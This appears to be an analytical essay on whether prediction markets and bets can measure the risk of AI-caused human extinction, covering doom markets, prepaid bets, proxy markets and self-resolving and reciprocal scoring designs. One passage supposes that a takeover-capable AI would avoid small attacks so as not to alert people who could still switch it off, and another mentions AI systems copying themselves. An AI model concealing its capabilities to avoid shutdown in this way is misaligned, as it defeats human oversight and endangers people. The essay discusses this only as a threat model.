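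This method can't test extinction markets, because they all resolve NO if humanity survives, and nobody would be left to check the results if it didn't. Suppose the true risk by 2030 is 14% and a market is priced at 14%. Anyone who checks its record in 2030 will see a 14% forecast of something that didn't happen, and they would see the same record if the true risk had been one in a million. More markets wouldn't help, since they would all be about the same world. Yudkowsky's market won't even resolve NO, because Manifold will cancel it first.

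A good record on elections is weak evidence that extinction markets are accurate, because election markets can pay traders on either side and settle fairly soon. *Prediction Markets are Somewhat Overrated Within EA* cites a study that found prediction markets fairly well calibrated in the short term but less so for events more than a month away. It also mentions a Manifold market titled "This market will resolve no" that was trading at 5%. Martin Randall's extinction market has also stood at 5%, and that price may reflect little more than traders' lack of interest in correcting it.

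### Do the prices respond to news?

If extinction prices carry information, they should move when important evidence about AI appears, ideally before most people have heard about it. Checking this would require a dated price history for each market, but only isolated prices are available. Dillard's market has one, from Accrue's *Markets by James Dillard*, which lists his markets. Yudkowsky's 2030 market has two, which show a fall from 21% to 13%.

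Much of that fall could reflect the passing of time. If the yearly risk is constant, a 21% chance of extinction between September 2023 and 2030 shrinks to about 17% by early 2025, because fewer years remain. The other 4 points of the fall could come from good news about AI, a change in who was trading, or a few large bets.

The public alarm of September 2026 could help test whether extinction prices carry information. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, it began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. But Axios notes that prominent figures had given similar estimates for years, including the AI pioneer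 Geoffrey Hinton, who had said 10% to 20%. A jump in extinction prices that week would therefore suggest that traders were reacting to publicity, or betting that others would. It would be better evidence of foresight if prices had risen before the alarm, as new AI systems showed more dangerous abilities.

Metastable's market on whether the price of Yudkowsky's doom market would rise comes closest to a formal test of this kind, because the September alarm fell within the quarter it covers. Accrue's *Markets by Metastable* shows that it had only 21 traders in June 2026, when they thought a rise unlikely. Their scepticism was reasonable, because with a constant yearly risk the price would have dropped to about 12% by August 2026. Staying above 21% would have required traders' estimate of the yearly risk to nearly double. The quarter is over, but no record of how the market resolved has turned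 up. Traders on either side of this market can be paid, because the outcome depends on what Manifold's users think about extinction rather than on whether extinction happens.

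## Bets and markets designed to avoid the payout problem

Metastable's market can pay both sides because it is about a price. A bet on extinction itself can also benefit both sides if the person who expects to die gets the money first.

### Prepaid bets

In a prepaid bet, the doubter pays first and gets the money back with a premium if the world survives. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who found Yudkowsky's fear of AI "fanciful", paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then, and his heirs can collect if necessary.

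Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a yearly return of 5.5% after inflation (1.055^13 ≈ 2). Caplan wrote that his bet with Yudkowsky was mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate anyone could double the money without it.

Suppose money otherwise earns 2% a year after inflation, so that $100 today is worth as much as $129 in 2030. A pessimist who spends the $100 straight away gives up $200 in 2030, but only if the world survives. With a probability of doom *p*, the bet breaks even when

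(1 − *p*) × 200 = 129

which gives *p* ≈ 35%. Someone who thinks doom is likelier than that should take the bet, and someone who thinks it less likely shouldn't.

The same figure doesn't apply to Caplan if the alternative was to save the $100. The bet gives Caplan $200 in 2030 instead of $129 if the world survives, and neither sum is any use if it doesn't. The probability of doom therefore doesn't affect the choice, just as it didn't for a buyer of NO shares. Caplan would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because the winnings would be just as impossible to collect.

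The bet also does not show that Yudkowsky put the risk above 35%. In a comment on the announcement, Yudkowsky said the idea came from losing two large bets in 2016, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. The bet was a humorous attempt to exploit Caplan's record by having him bet that the world would survive, and it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

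*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. The post gives no exact start date but says the money will double in "less than 4 years", which implies a real return of at least 19% a year. If money earns 2% a year elsewhere, Colburn breaks even when the probability of doom is about 46%. Nobody else had tried to make the same bet since Yudkowsky. Caplan argues that people who fear doom should be even more confident that he will lose than they were in 2017, because AI has advanced faster since then than most people expected.

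One reason for the lack of takers may be that the advance payment is worth less to a pessimist than it seems. If AI kills everyone, the pessimist may have only a short time to enjoy the money, and a pessimist who wants to be sure of repaying the debt can't spend it. Yudkowsky's $100 would then grow to $129 by 2030, leaving him $71 short if the world survived and gaining him nothing if it didn't. On those terms, the bet is bad even for someone who is 99% sure of doom. The two sides could agree to make repayment due a year after the deadline, so that the pessimist can spend everything and then earn it back. That helps only if both sides trust the pessimist's future earnings.

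Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing so. But someone who puts the risk at 50% also sees a 50% chance of living on with the debts, so declining to borrow is reasonable and doesn't show that the belief is insincere.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments on the 2017 bet how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unrepaid if the world ended. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% after inflation should do that instead, however high the risk of extinction. Other commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky might not pay Caplan back. If there is a 10% chance of default, Caplan's expected return if the world survives falls from 5.5% to 4.6% a year. The terms of a prepaid bet therefore depend on interest rates and trust in the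 borrower as well as the risk of extinction, and that trust would be hard to establish between strangers on a website.

A narrower version doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. One commenter reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals and the world survives anyway. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains on average if the chance of that outcome is below 1%.

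### Markets on events that people would survive

A proxy market needs no loan, and its winners can collect, because traders bet on a survivable event that might be evidence about the chance of extinction. Manifold has a set of markets meant to trace a "curve" of AI deaths, from small disasters to very large ones. The idea is that plagues, wars and financial crashes roughly follow a power law, in which multiplying the damage by a fixed factor divides the probability by some constant. If AI disasters do the same, the prices for smaller death tolls should indicate the chance of the largest.

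Suppose traders give a 10% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people and 5% to one that kills at least a million. The probability halves when the death toll rises a hundredfold. Going from a million deaths to eight billion takes nearly two more hundredfold increases, so the extrapolated chance of extinction is about 1.3%. Traders could collect on both markets used in the calculation.

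This only works if the curve continues smoothly. A commenter on Manifold's market about AI killing 5% of humanity implied that it doesn't, writing that in most such cases everyone would die. The commenter seems to be Eliezer Yudkowsky, since someone addressed him by that name in a reply and asked which part of the model makes AI jump from killing no one to killing everyone. One possible answer is that an AI capable of planning a takeover would avoid smaller attacks, since they would alert people who could still switch it off. The number of small disasters would then depend on accidents and criminals, while the chance of extinction would depend on other factors. In that case the 1.3% would be wrong, but no trader would lose mana for the error.

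If Yudkowsky is right, the upper end of the curve also has the original payout problem. Causes are also hard to assign. The same commenter suggested that a disaster of this size would most likely be a pandemic somebody built with the help of a weaker AI, and wondered whether that would count.

In *Futarchy, Xrisks and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong proposed betting on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or accidents in biotechnology. These happen repeatedly and people survive them, so overly optimistic traders lose as regularly as overly pessimistic ones. Armstrong's list contains no AI events, and it isn't obvious which ones would belong on it. Astronomers can learn something definite about how often meteors will hit from one that misses by 100,000 kilometres. Nobody has a comparable ratio for estimating the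 probability of extinction from, say, the number of AI systems caught copying themselves, and the market couldn't supply one.

Robin Hanson suggested trading tickets to refuges, shelters in which some people might survive a catastrophe. A ticket is worth more as the catastrophe becomes more likely, and its holder can benefit from being right. But its value depends on the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the refuge works. If the risk is 10% and the refuge saves half the people in it, a ticket gives its holder a 5% chance of being saved by the refuge. If the refuge saves only one person in a hundred, that chance falls to 0.1% and the ticket is worth a fiftieth as much, although the risk hasn't changed. Joshua Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, adds that the holder must have time to reach the shelter, and that the people at the door must still honour tickets. A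 low ticket price might therefore mean that traders think AI is safe, or that they think refuges won't work.

Pessimists could also bet on protective policies. Someone who expects doom without a moratorium on large data centres could buy YES on the moratorium, because if it passed they would have time to spend the winnings. This gives pessimists a bet worth making, but an observer could learn little from it about how pessimistic they are. As with the invasion of Taiwan, the risk of extinction would raise the contract's price slightly above the true probability of a moratorium, and the observer would already need to know that probability to work out the risk. Even the direction of this effect is debatable for people who want money in order to reduce the risk, because their money might be most useful when policy is nearly good enough and of little use if the moratorium passes comfortably.

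### Cancelling a market and reopening it

In Joshua's Manifold market *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to*, traders bet for about a week on which of some twenty answers was best, from a solution by an AI company to a worldwide slowdown. Joshua then resolved every answer N/A, which returned all the mana without making traders wait until 2060. Under the market's rules, if people and Manifold still exist in 2060, a moderator is supposed to reverse the N/A resolutions, put the mana back where it was, and pay each answer between 0 and 100% according to grades from the best experts available. Otherwise, the traders' reward is the small bonuses they earned for popular answers, plus "bragging rights".

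Joshua hoped this would work like a poll weighted by mana and be more accurate than an unweighted one. The market attracted 56 traders and about Ṁ12,000 in volume. At the end Joshua called it "a weird experiment" and wasn't sure that it had "generated that much insight". The trader who had complained that bad answers had no consequences also called the market a fantastic idea that needed more work. Another trader doubted that anyone in 2060 could tell which factor had been decisive, unless humanity escaped only narrowly.

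The question assumed survival, so its prices did not measure the risk of extinction. Using the same format for an extinction market would make its price a worse estimate of that risk. Returning traders' whole stake until the deadline has the same effect as lending it to them interest-free, so traders who care about the eventual payout would push YES to zero.

### Payment without an outcome

The remaining designs pay people soon, based on what other forecasters say. In November 2021, Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 11/15* suggested chaining markets together. To forecast whether America will have a larger economy than China in 2100, a site would open a market on what traders will think in five years, followed by another on what they will think five years after that, and so on until a final market on the real outcome. Each market could offer narrow price ranges to bet on, so someone who thinks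 a price of 50% should be 52% can earn a decent return within five years.

This considerably reduces the time cost for American GDP. But an extinction chain ends in a market where YES can never pay, so it has the same weakness as resale. The price falls to zero unless some people keep stating their honest opinion for their own reasons.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that scores forecasters without using the actual outcome. People make forecasts one after another, and each can see all the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market has a small fixed probability of stopping. When it stops, the site treats the last forecast as the truth and scores earlier forecasters by how much closer they moved the market to it.

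If the previous forecast was *q*₀, a trader changes it to *q*, and the last forecast turns out to be *r*, the trader's score is

*r* × ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

The table applies this to an extinction market that stands at 14% when the trader arrives, with a score of 1 worth Ṁ1,000.

| Trader's forecast | Payment if the last forecast is 10% | Payment if the last forecast is 30% |
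|---|---|---|
| 10% | +Ṁ7 | −Ṁ69 |
| 14% (no change) | Ṁ0 | Ṁ0 |
| 20% | −Ṁ29 | +Ṁ56 |
| 30% | −Ṁ109 | +Ṁ85 |

The best forecast in each column matches the final forecast. In an equivalent version with shares, a final forecast of 30% makes each YES share pay Ṁ0.30 and each NO share Ṁ0.70. Both versions pay out within days or weeks, so being right about extinction no longer prevents a trader from collecting.

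Traders may try to influence the last forecast instead of predicting it. To counter this, Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last *k* forecasters a flat fee and score only the earlier ones. At least *k* people then add their own information after each scored trader, which dilutes any false impression that trader has created. If the market has a 1% chance of stopping after each forecast and *k* is 20, it will collect 100 forecasts on average, and each trader has an 18% chance of getting only the flat fee.

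Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but a less tempting one because they would all earn nothing. The proof assumes that traders are rational and start from the same prior beliefs, so that they differ only in the evidence they have seen. It also assumes that each trader has some evidence of their own, and that these pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the true answer.

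AI extinction fits these conditions poorly. Yudkowsky and LeCun have read largely the same evidence and disagree mainly about how to interpret it, so a long series of forecasts might not lead them to agree. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers the design promising for a different purpose, also raises concerns about the assumptions that traders share a common prior, that they don't care about the outcome, and that forecasts don't affect it. Someone who wants governments to regulate AI has a reason to push an extinction forecast up, and an AI company's employee may have a reason to push it down. If one trader in ten is trying to move the forecast, about one market in ten will end on such a trader's forecast. Leaving the market open for years, so that the last forecaster knows more, would bring back the original bias, because only people who are still alive can make the last forecast.

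Manifold's *Self-resolving*, a topic page for markets that settle on their own price, warns that these markets generally aren't a good idea and can turn into Keynesian beauty contests. It recommends giving them at least some random chance of resolving normally. This is a sensible fix when the answer is merely expensive to find, as with a large medical trial, but an extinction market has no normal way to resolve YES.

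There is little experimental evidence on self-resolving markets. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders who have to guess what others will do will answer the question at face value, since the question is the only thing they all have in common. They found similar trading in self-resolving and ordinary markets, but had only six participants, too few for statistical conclusions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a larger market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The market got 75% of the outcomes right, and the organisers eventually settled it at its final prices. But the traders had expected a normal resolution when they bet, so their accuracy isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work.

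Srinivasan and colleagues reported no experiment on their version, and work from 2026 has mostly added new designs. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market that picks the winning side at random, with a probability equal to the final price, and argues that participants would openly share what they know. *Evidence Markets* (2026) would let traders submit evidence and use it to settle the question, which might suit a disputed fact better than an event that hasn't happened.

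### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) replaces the sequence of traders with separate groups of forecasters. Each forecaster predicts another group's median forecast and earns less as the squared difference between the two grows. If the other group's median for extinction is 3%, a prediction of 5% is off by 2 points and has a penalty of 4, while a prediction of 10% is off by 7 points and has a penalty of 49. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for its long-range questions.

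Karger and colleagues illustrate the method's main weakness with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They would win the same prize whether they all did serious research and answered 500 million, did a quick search and answered 100 million, or did nothing and answered zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and expect that research to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do it too. The method therefore relies on recruiting people who have strong records and know that the others do too.

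That second condition is the difficult one to meet for extinction. The tournament's experts and superforecasters remained far apart after months of work. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other group won't know. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But an AI company employee who has seen an alarming result from an unreleased model can't assume that anyone on the other team will learn of it, and would score better by ignoring it.

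In an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, reciprocal scoring did well on ten questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a few weeks ahead. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, −0.53 with ordinary scoring against the real outcomes, and −0.34 for people with no reward for accuracy. Ordinary scoring did slightly better on a second measure, based on each person's full range of estimates. However, the reciprocal group was predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters, who were themselves competing to be right about the real outcomes. The experiment shows that people can be scored against a reliable panel instead of the real outcomes, but it did not test what happens when the panel can't be scored against real outcomes either.

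A second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save, which nobody could check directly. Alexander noted that the teams' answers were closely correlated. He was "really excited" about the method, though he thought it less obviously resistant to bias than a prediction market. He said he wouldn't have been too impressed if the forecasters had matched the best published study, because they might have found it and copied it.
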